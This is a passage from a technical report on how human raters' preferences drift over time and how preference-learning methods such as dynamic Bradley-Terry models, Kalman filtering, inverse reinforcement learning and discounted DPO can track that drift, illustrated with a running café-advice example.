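Rasch measurement requires this condition. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies the approach to ratings of hate speech, explains that the data must fit the model, not the other way round. A question that works differently for different groups therefore counts as a defect in the questionnaire.

The standard checks test whether a single question works differently for different groups of raters. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a teaching chapter on AI evaluation, lists several, including the Mantel-Haenszel test. A developer could use this test to compare old and new raters who choose blunt answers equally often on all the other comparisons. If 50 per cent of the old raters but 70 per cent of the matched new ones choose the blunt answer to the café question, that question works differently for the two groups, perhaps because the new raters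 live where cafés have been closing.

The check works only because most of the questions have not shifted. If every question shifted by the same amount, matching on the other questions would hide the shift.

Health researchers know this last case as response shift. A patient's answers about their quality of life may change for reasons other than their health. The patient may recalibrate the scale, so that pain they once called 8 out of 10 is now a 6. They may reprioritise, for instance by caring less about work and more about family. Or they may come to understand "quality of life" differently. In this report's terms, only reprioritising is a value change.

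Researchers sometimes ask patients after treatment to rate their earlier condition again. If a patient rated their pain 6 before treatment and 6 afterward, but now says the earlier pain was an 8, the patient's use of the scale has apparently shifted by 2 points and the pain has eased. But the patient may also misremember the earlier pain. A rater who reviews last year's comparison has an easier task, because they can reread both answers.

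### Instructions, tiredness and moving thresholds

A change in the instructions can suddenly change raters' answers. OpenAI's instructions for the summary ratings capped accuracy at 5 out of 7 for any summary containing something absent from the article. If a new version dropped that rule, a rater might raise the score of a summary with one harmless addition from 5 to 7 without changing their view of it. Comparisons have no such cap, but an instruction to "reward directness" would affect answers to the café question in much the same way.

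Changing how raters are paid may also change their answers. Tseng, Stent and Maida (2020), in *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects*, a guide based on a workshop at Bloomberg, warn that paying per item may encourage speed, while flat pay with quality targets may encourage care.

Tiredness alone could produce the whole café shift. Suppose fresh raters choose the blunt answer 40 per cent of the time. When tired, they pick the shorter answer, which is the blunt one, without much thought on half of the comparisons. Tired raters then choose the blunt answer 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1, or 70 per cent of the time. If longer hours mean that raters who were never tired before are now tired for two thirds of their comparisons, the pooled share rises from 40 to 60 per cent. The developer could recognise this pattern because answers would change during the working day and return to normal by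 the next morning.

Grading can also change the grader's criteria. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) studied nine practitioners using a tool to evaluate language model outputs. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they learned what their criteria should be by grading, and some criteria depended on the particular outputs they saw. The researchers called this criteria drift. Because the study was qualitative and had nine participants, it shows that the effect occurs but not how large it is. Where it does occur, early grades are suspect, since the same person might grade those outputs differently later.

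A rater's threshold for a category can move simply because the category becomes rare. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari and colleagues (2018) showed participants 1,000 dots one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some participants, the share of blue dots fell from 50 to 6 per cent, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Similar shifts appeared when threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rare. With the dots, the effect persisted even when the researchers warned participants about it and paid them to resist it.

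Raters who flag harmful answers could likewise begin to flag borderline ones as an assistant improves. Suppose that 20 per cent of its answers are harmful and another 20 per cent are borderline, and raters flag only the harmful ones. A year later, 5 per cent are harmful and 20 per cent are still borderline, but raters now also flag three quarters of the borderline answers. They still flag 20 per cent of all answers, so the developer sees no progress even though harmful answers have fallen by three quarters. Comparisons may be less vulnerable to this shift because choosing the better of two answers does not require a threshold for harm, but Levari and colleagues tested only yes-or-no judgements.

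### Collecting data that keeps the causes apart

Developers can distinguish most of these causes if they plan for them before collecting the data. For each comparison, they should record the rater's identity, the date, the version of the instructions, and the comparison's position in the rater's shift. Identities can be random codes, as long as a returning rater keeps the same one.

Raters must also rate some of the same items. Suppose one rater gives a batch of answers an average of 5 and another gives a different batch an average of 4. The second batch may be worse, or the second rater may be harsher. If both also rate a shared set, and their averages there are 5.0 and 4.4, then the second rater's harshness accounts for 0.6 of the 1-point gap and the difference between the batches accounts for the other 0.4. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend that three to five people rate each output.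 They add that repeated ratings are not enough if one group of raters shares no items with other raters.

Anchor items, which are comparisons repeated unchanged on different dates, create the same overlap across time. Comparing answers to the same items also removes the effect of a changing mix of prompts. When the instructions change, the developer can give the old version to a random half of the raters for a week and the new version to the rest. If 44 per cent choose the blunt answer under the old version and 56 per cent under the new one, the revision accounts for the 12-point difference.

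| Cause | Pattern on the anchor items |
|---|---|
| Rater turnover | Stayers' answers hold steady, and joiners differ from leavers |
| A shift in workload | Each rater's answers hold steady, but some raters supply more of them |
| Revised instructions | Raters on the old and new versions differ in the same week |
| Tiredness | Answers change during a shift and recover by the next one |
| Effects of experience | Recruits whom a lottery assigned to different start dates differ on the same day |
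| Value change | Stayers' answers move under the same instructions and do not move back |

The plan would require about 2,400 independent answers from stayers at each date to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting their rise from 0.42 to 0.46. If one comparison in twenty is an anchor item, the developer would need about 48,000 comparisons from stayers each time. Comparing each rater's answers with their own earlier answers to the same items would reduce the number needed.

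Anchor items also have weaknesses. Raters may remember a comparison and repeat their answer out of habit. An item's meaning can also change while its wording stays the same. In Kiley and Vaisey's data, the question about confidence in the leadership of the executive branch showed the most lasting change. The estimate of $\phi$ was 0.95 for the panel during which a new president took office, and 0.57 for the next panel, when the same president was in office throughout. Many people had changed their answer because the question now referred to someone else. Similarly, the plan in the café question would be riskier in a recession, and raters might choose the warning even if they valued candour no more than before.

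The last row of the table is also less conclusive than it looks. Stayers whose answers change and don't change back may have come to value candour more, recalibrated what counts as too harsh, or learned which answers their employer approves of. Each of these would shift answers to every anchor item about bluntness in the same direction and leave identical records of who answered, when and under which instructions. To tell these explanations apart, the developer would need other evidence, such as the raters' stated reasons or the advice they choose for themselves outside work.

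## Statistical models in which preferences vary over time

A developer who has recorded dates and repeated anchor items still has to estimate current preferences from the answers. Fitting only the latest week would give a noisy estimate. In the café example, fitting the whole year gave a score difference of zero, which was wrong at both dates.

Statisticians deal with this by making each score a function of time. In the dynamic Bradley-Terry model, option $i$ has the score $r_i(t)$ at time $t$, and

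$$P(i \text{ chosen over } j \text{ at time } t) = \sigma\big(r_i(t) - r_j(t)\big)$$

The equation alone does not limit how scores change from one day to the next, so old comparisons would carry no information about today's scores. Each method therefore assumes something about how scores change, and this assumption determines how much weight old comparisons get.

Since only differences between scores matter, the analyst needs a convention to fix their level at each date. A common one makes the scores sum to zero, which can mislead. Suppose raters' liking for one of three answers rises by 0.9 and their liking for the other two doesn't change. The first answer's score then rises by 0.6 and the other two fall by 0.3 each, as though raters now liked them less.

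### Smoothing the comparisons

Bong, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model*, assume that the probability of each choice changes smoothly and at a limited rate. To estimate the scores at time $t$, they weight every comparison by how close it is in time to $t$ and fit an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to the weighted counts. They then rank the options by score.

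The weights come from a kernel, usually a bell curve centred on $t$, whose width is called the bandwidth. With a bandwidth of one month, a comparison made a month before or after $t$ counts 61 per cent as much as one made at $t$. This falls to 14 per cent at two months and 1 per cent at three months.

Smoothing helps most when data are sparse. If an answer lost its only comparison this week, a fit to this week's data alone would give it a score of minus infinity. With smoothing, a win in a neighbouring week can keep its score finite.

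Bong and colleagues simulated 50 options over 50 time steps, with one comparison per pair at each step. Fitting each step separately gave ranks that were wrong by 3.75 places on average, and smoothing across time steps reduced this error to 2.29. But both methods mispredicted 37 per cent of held-out comparisons. When the simulated choices did not follow the Bradley-Terry model, smoothing still halved the ranking error, but both methods mispredicted 49 per cent of comparisons, which is close to chance. A much more accurate ranking can therefore barely improve predictions of single choices.

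The choice of bandwidth is a compromise between noise and lag. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model*, prove that with high probability the relative error of their smoothed scores is at most

$$C_1\sqrt{\frac{1}{nMh}} + C_2h^2$$

where $n$ is the number of options, $M$ the smallest number of comparisons for any pair, $h$ the bandwidth, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. Halving the bandwidth raises the first term, which comes from chance, by 41 per cent. It cuts the second term, which comes from movement in the scores, by three quarters. The best bandwidth shrinks only with the fifth root of the amount of data, so halving it takes 32 times as many comparisons.

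This bound covers dates inside the period, but a developer usually cares about the last date. Suppose the share choosing the blunt answer rises steadily from 40 to 60 per cent over the year, and the bandwidth is three months. In the middle of the year, the lower shares before and the higher shares after cancel out, so the estimate is correct. On the last day there are no later data, so the estimate is 56 per cent instead of 60.

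Bong and colleagues choose the bandwidth by leaving out one comparison at a time and testing how well the rest predict it. This could go wrong with paid raters. If tired raters all pick the shorter answer one afternoon, their other choices can help predict the one left out, which may lead to a bandwidth short enough to fit that afternoon's choices.

Tian and colleagues' method avoids the repeated optimisation that fitting a Bradley-Terry model requires. It uses a random walk between options, in which a step to a rival is more likely the more often that rival wins in the smoothed data. Each option's score is the long-run share of time the walk spends there. In the café example, if the blunt answer's current share is 60 per cent, the walk steps from cautious to blunt with probability 0.3 and back with probability 0.2. It therefore spends 60 per cent of its time at the blunt answer in the long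 run, and $\log(0.6/0.4)$ is again 0.41. A new comparison changes only two rows of the table of step probabilities, so a short formula can update the scores exactly.

### Tracking a hidden score

Latent-state models treat the score as a hidden quantity that moves a little at random between observations. If $d_t$ is the blunt answer's score minus the cautious one's, and $y_t$ is the difference that a new batch of comparisons suggests, the simplest version is

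$$d_t = d_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad y_t = d_t + e_t$$

The drift $\varepsilon_t$ has variance $Q$, and the sampling error $e_t$ has variance $R$. This is a random walk with no preferred direction, and changes tend to last. Glicko, a rating system that the statistician Mark Glickman developed for chess, works similarly. It gives each player a rating and a measure of uncertainty, which grows while the player is inactive.

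The Kalman filter is the standard way to update such an estimate. Suppose the old estimate of the difference is −0.41 with a variance of 0.005, about what 830 comparisons would give. In a new batch of 100 comparisons, raters choose the blunt answer 60 times, which gives an estimate of +0.41 with a variance of about $1/(100 \times 0.6 \times 0.4)$, or 0.042.

The filter first adds $Q$ to the old variance, because the score may have moved since the old data came in. It then computes the gain, which is the fraction of the distance to the new figure that the estimate should cover:

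$$K = \frac{0.005 + Q}{0.005 + Q + 0.042}, \qquad \text{new estimate} = -0.41 + K \times 0.82$$

| Drift variance $Q$ | Typical movement since the old data | Gain | New estimate | Identical batches needed before the estimate favours the blunt answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.11 | −0.32 | 8 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.26 | −0.19 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.71 | +0.17 | 1 |

Every row uses the same data, so whether the developer concludes that raters now prefer the blunt answer depends only on the assumption about drift. If further batches look the same, all three estimates eventually have the same sign, but the slowest takes eight batches to reach it.

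A developer can partly learn $Q$ from the data by calculating how probable the new batch was under each value. A result this far from the old estimate is more than 60 times as probable with the largest drift variance in the table as with the smallest. But a batch from tired raters would support a large $Q$ just as strongly. The filter models only lasting movement and independent sampling error, while fatigue is temporary and can skew the whole batch in the same direction.

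The estimate also depends on the assumed sampling error. If a few raters supplied the whole batch, their 100 answers might contain only as much information as 25 independent ones. The variance $R$ would then be about 0.167, and the new estimate would be −0.09 even with the largest drift variance. Treating correlated answers as independent can therefore make a learner follow a change that the data do not support.

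New data can also change estimates of past preferences. TrueSkill Through Time, a rating method from Microsoft researchers, passes information both backwards and forwards through a player's history. Doing the same in the café example with the smallest drift variance moves the old estimate from −0.41 to −0.32, which implies that raters were never as cautious as they seemed. With the largest drift variance, the estimate moves only to −0.38, because the model attributes nearly all of the difference to a change since then.

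### A few abrupt changes

Switching models assume that preferences stay constant for long stretches and then change abruptly. In the simplest kind, a person is in one of a few hidden states, each with its own scores, and at each step has a fixed probability of moving to another.

Suppose the difference can only be −0.41 or +0.41. It was −0.41 before the new batch, and the prior probability of a switch to +0.41 was 1 per cent. A switch multiplies the probability of each blunt choice by 1.5 and divides that of each cautious choice by 1.5. If the batch has 60 blunt choices and 40 cautious ones, the odds of a switch grow by a factor of $1.5^{20}$, about 3,300, which raises its probability to 97 per cent. With 52 blunt choices and 48 cautious ones, the factor is about 5 and the probability is 5 per cent.

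A switching model therefore barely adjusts to a small deviation and adjusts almost completely to a large one, whereas the filter moves by the same fraction of any deviation. The switching model's result still depends on how often the developer expects a switch. If the developer had expected one only once in 10,000 batches, 60 blunt choices would raise the probability of a switch to just 25 per cent.

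This model suits a person who returns to earlier preferences, because it keeps the scores for each state. It is a poor fit for a slow rise from 40 to 60 per cent, which it has to represent as one or more sudden jumps.

### Inferring changing goals from behaviour

People also reveal preferences through what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from recorded actions, on the assumption that the person or animal was pursuing reward, perhaps imperfectly. The standard version fits one fixed reward function, although a thirsty animal may want something else after drinking.

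Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let the reward vary by combining a few "goal maps", each of which assigns a reward to every place. If $u_k(s)$ is the reward of place $s$ on map $k$, the reward at time $t$ is

$$r_t(s) = \sum_k \alpha_{k,t}\,u_k(s)$$

The maps stay fixed while their weights $\alpha_{k,t}$ follow a random walk, the same assumption as in the café filter. Keeping the maps fixed makes the estimation feasible. A separate reward for each of 127 places at each of 500 steps would require 63,500 numbers, but two maps and their weights require only 1,254.

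The researchers applied the method to recordings of mice exploring a 127-node labyrinth in the dark for seven hours. For mice kept short of water, the fitted model had one map with reward at the water port and another with reward at home. In a simulation with known rewards, the method recovered the maps and weights accurately, but the simulated weights followed a random walk, which made the test favourable to the method.

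Other researchers doubt that animals' goals change smoothly. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) models an animal as switching between separate goals. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) presents SWIRL, a model that also accounts for what the animal did before.

History matters in the labyrinth because a mouse could collect water at most once every 90 seconds, so it might leave the port after drinking even though it still valued water. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, use a small neural network to summarise the animal's past and predict its current goal. They tested it on a simulated agent whose probability of giving up rose with each barrier it met, from 15 per cent after one to 30 per cent after two, and so on up to 90 per cent. A model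 with a constant switching probability cannot represent this rise. It predicted the agent's actions nearly as well as the neural network model, but it was worse at recovering what the agent wanted after giving up.

On held-out data from the mouse recordings, the network had a log-likelihood of −0.65, against −0.73 for SWIRL. If these are averages per move, the typical probability given to the mouse's actual move rose from 48 to 52 per cent. Sheng and colleagues left the smooth model out of this comparison, so the result supports a richer use of history but does not show whether goals change gradually or abruptly. The number of goals was also partly the researchers' choice. They used three, although the fit levelled off only at about four.

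All of these methods analyse complete recordings. *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (Krishnamurthy and Yin, 2021) instead studies an observer who updates an estimate of the reward while watching other algorithms learn. The observer's step size, which scales each update, stays constant, whereas many learning algorithms shrink it over time so that the estimate settles down. A running average, for example, moves by only a thousandth of the gap between its estimate and the new observation at the thousandth observation, which is too little to follow a reward that has just changed. A constant step of 0.05 would close half the gap to the new reward in about 14 observations, but the estimate would never stop fluctuating.

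Krishnamurthy and Yin analyse rewards that jump at random, either more slowly than the observer learns, at the same speed, or faster. When the speeds match, the estimate remains random even in the mathematical limit of very small steps, and its behaviour switches with the reward. Their guarantees hold only in that limit, so they do not establish how many observations a real system would need.

### Why time makes rewards harder to identify

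Even unlimited data on behaviour would not determine a person's reward function. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple example: someone who moves from A to B may like B or dislike A. They then use a known result to describe every reward that fits the same behaviour. If $\pi_t(a|s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$ at time $t$, these rewards are

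$$r_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a|s) + \nu_t(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu_{t+1}(s')\big]$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight on the future, $s'$ is the next situation, and $\nu$ can be any function that is zero at the end. Each choice of $\nu$ gives a different reward but the same behaviour.

Suppose someone attends a cookery course in spring and holds the diploma in autumn, with no discounting. Perhaps they enjoyed the classes, which were worth 2 to them, and the diploma was worth nothing. They would behave the same way if the classes were worth nothing and they attended only for a diploma worth 2. An analyst could therefore read the same behaviour as an interest that faded by autumn or as one that only appeared then.

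With a fixed reward, the analyst estimates one number for each situation. If the reward can vary over time, the analyst must estimate one for each situation at each time step. For a grid of 25 places over 50 steps, that means estimating 1,250 numbers instead of 25.

Shehab and colleagues narrow the possibilities by choosing the reward with the fewest switches. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the record. It extends an interval for as long as one constant reward can explain the behaviour in it, then starts a new one. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of switches.

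The algorithm needs a lot of data. In simulations with five true switches, it found all five from 8 million recorded trajectories, an average of 3.5 from 1 million, and about one from 200,000. With less data, a constant reward is harder to rule out, so the algorithm tends to find too few switches. A person might therefore appear to have constant values only because the record is short.

The researchers also tested a second method, which looks for a reward built from few features and does not assume a random walk. They inferred rewards in one grid and used them to predict behaviour in two others. In both, the second method predicted behaviour better than either Ashwood and colleagues' method or a method with a fixed reward. The fixed-reward method did better than Ashwood and colleagues' method in one new grid and worse in the other, so allowing the reward to vary did not by itself guarantee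 better predictions.

The strength of a preference is also hard to measure. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, points out that the choices of a perfect maximiser reveal only the order of the options. If such a person comes to like their favourite twice as much, their choices stay the same. Models with random errors do recover strength, but they infer it from how consistent the choices are. In Ashwood and colleagues' model, larger weights mean more predictable moves. The model has no separate parameter for carelessness, so it could not distinguish a tired mouse wandering at random from one that had stopped caring about water and home.

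### People who are still learning

Behaviour can also change because a person has learned something. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) models a demonstrator whose reward function never changes but who doesn't know at first which actions lead to reward. After each attempt, the demonstrator updates their estimates of the value of each action. For each possible reward function, the observer simulates how a learner with that function would have responded to the same experiences, then favours the functions that best predict what the demonstrator did next.

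Their simplest example has two buttons, one of which usually yields an apple and the other a banana. Suppose instead that each button yields either fruit half the time. Someone who has learned this has no reason to prefer a button, so their choices contain no information about their taste in fruit. But if someone who is still learning gets a banana and then tries the other button, they seem to have been disappointed by the banana. Changes in behaviour can therefore be evidence about values that have not changed.

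An observer who ignores the fact that a demonstrator is still learning can fail to infer the demonstrator's reward function. Giles and Chan simulated learners in a small grid with 25 possible reward functions, so a blind guess would give the true one a probability of 4 per cent. An observer who assumed that the demonstrator already knew the grid gave the true function barely more than that after 181 attempts. A rough model of the learning was often good enough. In one case, the observer gave the true function a probability of at least 20 per cent across a wide range of wrong settings for how the demonstrator learned. All of the demonstrators were simulated, and the observer saw every experience they learned from, which a chatbot developer would not.

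The mistake is easy to reproduce in the café example. Suppose raters value a warning at +1 if the café would fail and at −1 if it would succeed, and believe that it will fail with probability $q$. The blunt answer then leads by

$$q \times 1 + (1-q) \times (-1) = 2q - 1$$

If raters believe at the start of the year that 30 per cent of such cafés fail, the difference is −0.4 and they choose the blunt answer 40 per cent of the time. If they then read about closures and come to believe that 70 per cent fail, the difference is +0.4 and they choose it 60 per cent of the time. This change in belief produces the whole shift described in the first section, even though the raters still care about the same things.

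A dynamic Bradley-Terry model would track this change correctly but would not identify its cause. The score depends on both a value and a belief, so a difference of 0.4 fits a value of 1 with a belief of 70 per cent as well as a value of 2 with a belief of 60 per cent. The developer could separate the two by stating the failure rate in the prompt and repeating that version as an anchor item. If raters accept the stated rate and their answers still change, changing beliefs about how often cafés fail cannot explain the shift.

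## Giving recent feedback more weight

A developer can keep the ordinary Bradley-Terry model or DPO loss and give older comparisons less weight, instead of modelling how scores change over time. This adds one parameter, which controls how quickly a comparison loses weight as it ages.

### Discount factors and sliding windows

A discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of a comparison once for every time step of its age. With weekly steps and a factor of 0.95, this week's comparisons count in full, those from ten weeks ago count 60 per cent and those from a year ago count 7 per cent. If every step brings the same amount of data, the weights add up to

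$$1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

For a factor of 0.95, this total is 20 steps' worth of data. *QueryMarket* (2026), a paper on buying data for a model that keeps learning, calls it the effective memory size. The half-life, the age at which a comparison has lost half its weight, is $\log 0.5/\log 0.95$, or 13.5 steps.

A sliding window gives full weight to feedback from the last fixed number of steps and drops everything older. Averages computed with a factor of 0.95 and with a window of 39 steps have the same sampling error. The data in both are 19 steps old on average, so both averages lag equally far behind a steady drift.

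Discounting and a sliding window respond differently to an abrupt change. Ten steps after the change, new data make up 40 per cent of the discounted weight but only 26 per cent of the window. After 39 steps, the window contains only new data, while 14 per cent of the discounted weight still comes from data collected before the change.

Discounting is also easier to compute than a window. The learner multiplies its running totals by 0.95 and adds the newest data, whereas with a window it has to store old data so it can remove them later. *CRPS Learning* (2021), a paper on combining forecasts, gives this as the reason online learners usually prefer exponential forgetting. It also warns that this method loses long-run guarantees because old data fade too quickly. Suppose preferences never change and 20 comparisons come in each week. With a factor of 0.95, the standard error of the estimated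 share never falls below 1.8 percentage points, while with a plain average it would fall to 0.5 points after ten years.

Without any forgetting, though, a learner with a long history is slow to correct itself. *ParetoBandit* (2026), a system that distributes requests among language models, discounts old records because a learner that doesn't may need hundreds or thousands of new observations to override stale ones. But discounting also makes the system less certain about any option it has not used recently, and without a cap on this uncertainty it would eventually choose expensive options just to learn about them again. Preference data have a similar problem with rare topics. If raters last saw questions about closing a business a year ago, those comparisons now count only 7 per cent as much as new ones, even if nobody's views on the topic have changed.

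### How fast to forget

Suppose the share of raters choosing the blunt answer to the café question rises steadily from 40 to 60 per cent over 52 weeks. The developer collects 20 comparisons a week and wants to know the share in the last week.

| Discount factor | Lag behind the true share (points) | Standard error (points) | Typical total error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 10.0 | 1.5 | 10.1 |
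| 0.95 | 5.9 | 1.9 | 6.2 |
| 0.85 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Forgetting faster reduces the lag but leaves less data to average. A factor of 0.5 is about as bad as 0.95, because 0.5 leaves too little data and 0.95 causes too much lag.

The best compromise has a simple formula if the score follows a random walk, as in the Kalman filter example. Let $Q$ again be the variance of the score's movement in one step and $R$ the variance of the sampling error in one step's data. A discounted average is the same as an estimate $m$ that moves a fixed fraction $a = 1-\gamma$ of the way towards each new observation $y$:

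$$m_t = m_{t-1} + a\,(y_t - m_{t-1})$$

Let $P$ be the variance of the estimate's error. As in the filter, movement between observations raises it to $P+Q$. The update then keeps a fraction $1-a$ of the old error and adds a fraction $a$ of the new sampling error. Once the error has settled to a constant level,

$$P = (1-a)^2(P+Q) + a^2R, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P = \frac{(1-a)^2Q + a^2R}{a(2-a)} \approx \frac{Q}{2a} + \frac{aR}{2}$$

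The approximation holds for small $a$. The first term is the error from lagging behind the score, and the second is the error from noise. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at $a = \sqrt{Q/R}$.

With 100 comparisons per step, $R$ is about 0.042. If the score typically moves by 0.01 per step, $Q$ is 0.0001 and the best $a$ is 0.049, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0.95. If the score typically moves by 0.03, the best discount factor is about 0.85. Choosing a discount factor therefore requires guessing how fast preferences move.

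A rough guess for $a$ is often good enough. Using $c$ times the best $a$ multiplies the squared error by $(c+1/c)/2$, so being wrong by a factor of two raises the error by 25 per cent, and being wrong by a factor of ten makes it about five times as large.

Errors of that size are possible because $Q$ is rarely known. The developer sees only answers, which mix drift with noise. There may also be no single right value, because preferences can stay the same for months and then change within a week. Volatile periods call for a smaller discount factor than stable ones (*Discounted Online Convex Optimization*, 2025).

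### A discounted version of DPO

Son and colleagues apply discounting to language models in Non-Stationary DPO (NS-DPO). They assume that each comparison comes from a dynamic Bradley-Terry model, with whatever reward function held on its date, but they fit only the reward function that holds now. If $T$ is the present, $t_i$ is the date of comparison $i$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(i)$ is the ordinary DPO loss on that comparison, the new loss is

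$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NS}} = \sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(i)$$

The newest comparisons, from step $T-1$, have a weight of 1. Each comparison pushes the model in the same direction as in ordinary DPO, but older comparisons push it less. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the method approaches ordinary DPO.

In the first section, a developer trained a model on data that were three quarters old and one quarter new. The model was blunt only 12 per cent of the time, although 60 per cent of current raters wanted bluntness. Suppose the old data are 52 weeks old and a comparison's weight shrinks by a factor of 0.95 per week. Each old comparison then counts 0.07 times as much as a new one. The weighted share of blunt choices rises from 0.45 to 0.57, and the trained model is blunt 93 per cent of the time. A model trained only on the new data would be blunt 98 per cent of the time.

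### Learning error, tracking error and the regret bound

To analyse the method, Son and colleagues separate two sources of error. Let $o_i$ be 1 if the rater in comparison $i$ chose a given answer and 0 otherwise, let $p_{t_i}$ be the probability of that choice on the day, and let $p_T$ be the probability now. Then

$$o_i - p_T = \underbrace{(o_i - p_{t_i})}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{(p_{t_i} - p_T)}_{\text{tracking}}$$

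The first part is chance and would exist even if preferences never changed. The second part produces the tracking error, which is the part of a learner's error due to data from preferences that have since changed. For a café comparison from a year ago, the second part is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20. More comparisons from that date would average out the chance part but would not change the −0.20.

The size of the tracking error depends on how much preferences moved, and the analysis limits this with a variation budget, an upper limit on the total change in the true preferences over a period. If $\theta_t^*$ is the list of parameters describing the best policy at time $t$, the budget $B_T$ satisfies

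$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\lVert\theta_{t+1}^*-\theta_t^*\rVert_2 \le B_T$$

The sum counts every change along the way, including changes that are later reversed. If the café score difference is the only parameter, a rise from −0.41 to +0.41 uses 0.82 of the budget, whether it happens overnight or over a year. A rise followed by a return to −0.41 uses 1.64, even though the difference ends where it started.

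For $d$ parameters, the theorem sets the discount factor at

$$\gamma = 1-\left(\frac{B_T}{dT}\right)^{1/2}$$

Faster drift again calls for faster forgetting. With one parameter, 52 weeks and a budget of 0.82, the factor is 0.87.

The theorem then bounds the regret, which here is the difference in expected reward, judged by today's preferences, between the best policy and the trained one. Dynamic regret adds up such losses over time, but this measure concerns only the present. With $n$ comparisons, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of order

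$$d\,B_T^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}$$

For a fixed budget, halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. Standard methods for fixed preferences need only four times as much, because their rate is $n^{-1/2}$. Son and colleagues' rate matches an earlier result for noisy labels, not the standard rate, though they say it matches that of stationary approaches.

The theorem covers log-linear policies, in which training adjusts only the weights on fixed features of each prompt and answer. It also requires data from every time step and a budget known in advance. Son and colleagues write in their abstract that "the exact nature of the preference drift is not known". The drift's shape is unknown, but the recommended discount factor depends on its total size.

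The bound is also too strong as stated. Suppose raters favour the cautious answer throughout the record and switch to the blunt one just after the last comparison. The variation is 0.82 regardless of the record's length, so the bound shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. But no comparison reflects the new preference, so the trained model stays wrong however much data it has. The mistake is in the step that bounds the tracking error, where the proof replaces a sum over all time steps with twice a sum over the steps after each change. This fails when a change comes at the end, because almost no steps follow it. The theorem seems to need an extra condition, for example that the drift is spread evenly over the record.

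Even with such a condition, the bound would not cover drift that never slows down. If preferences move by the same amount every week for years, the budget grows in proportion to the data, and the bound grows as well.

### Experiments with simulated drift

In the first experiment, Son and colleagues used a model with eight parameters to generate comparisons between 16 possible answers, with 20 comparisons at each of 100 steps. The true parameters stayed at (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) for 33 steps, rotated gradually to (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1) over the next 33, and then stayed there. The test used the preferences at step 101. Accuracy is the share of test pairs that the trained policy ranks correctly.

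Ordinary DPO did worst. NS-DPO stayed above 80 per cent for any discount factor from 0.5 to 0.97, and began to behave like DPO at higher values. The theorem's formula gives a discount factor of about 0.94 for this rotation, which is within the 0.5 to 0.97 range.

A version of DPO with a sliding window did about as well in the end, but its result depended more on the window length. The best window was 33 steps, about the length of the final stable period. A window of 10 steps reached a similar accuracy more slowly, and windows long enough to include the rotation did worse.

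In the remaining experiments, the researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an openly available language model from 2023. One experiment used survey questions about global issues and the distribution of each country's answers. The labels followed American opinion for the first third of the period, gradually shifted to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion, and stayed there for the last third. The researchers kept only answers whose probabilities differed by at least 0.2 between the two countries. NS-DPO, with a factor of 0.95, exceeded 60 per cent accuracy, while methods that ignored time reached about 55 per cent.

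The researchers also tried writing the time step into the prompt so that ordinary DPO could learn the trend by itself. This made no meaningful difference, possibly because the test step, 101, never occurred in training, so the model would have had to extrapolate from the steps it had seen.

Another experiment simulated an abrupt change. One reward model labelled the comparisons up to a certain step and a different one labelled the rest. The researchers varied the date of the switch and the share of comparisons on which the two reward models disagreed, from 50 to 100 per cent. The discount factor was always 0.95, and simple arithmetic shows how much it shifts the balance:

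| First step with new labels | New labels as a share of the data | New labels as a share of the discounted weight |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

When the switch comes at step 81 and every label changes, four fifths of the labels reflect the old preference, so ordinary DPO learns it. With discounting, the new labels outweigh the old ones. Son and colleagues report that NS-DPO beat methods without discounting by up to about 20 percentage points, with the largest gaps when the switch came late and most labels changed. When the reward models disagreed on 70 per cent of comparisons or fewer, NS-DPO and DPO did about equally well. They also matched when there was no switch, which the researchers take as a reason to use NS-DPO even when drift is uncertain.

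That advice suits a dataset of 10,000 comparisons better than a small one. With a discount factor of 0.95 over 100 steps, the data have about the same sampling error as 39 steps at full weight, or 3,900 comparisons, which was apparently enough here. A developer with a tenth of the data would have the equivalent of 390 comparisons and might notice the added sampling error.

The last experiment switched from a reward for helpfulness to one for safety. NS-DPO did better than the methods without discounting, and its lead grew as the switch moved closer to the present. But here the researchers calculated the discount factor from the date of the switch, $t_{cp}$:

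$$\gamma = 1-\frac{\log 100}{100-t_{cp}}$$

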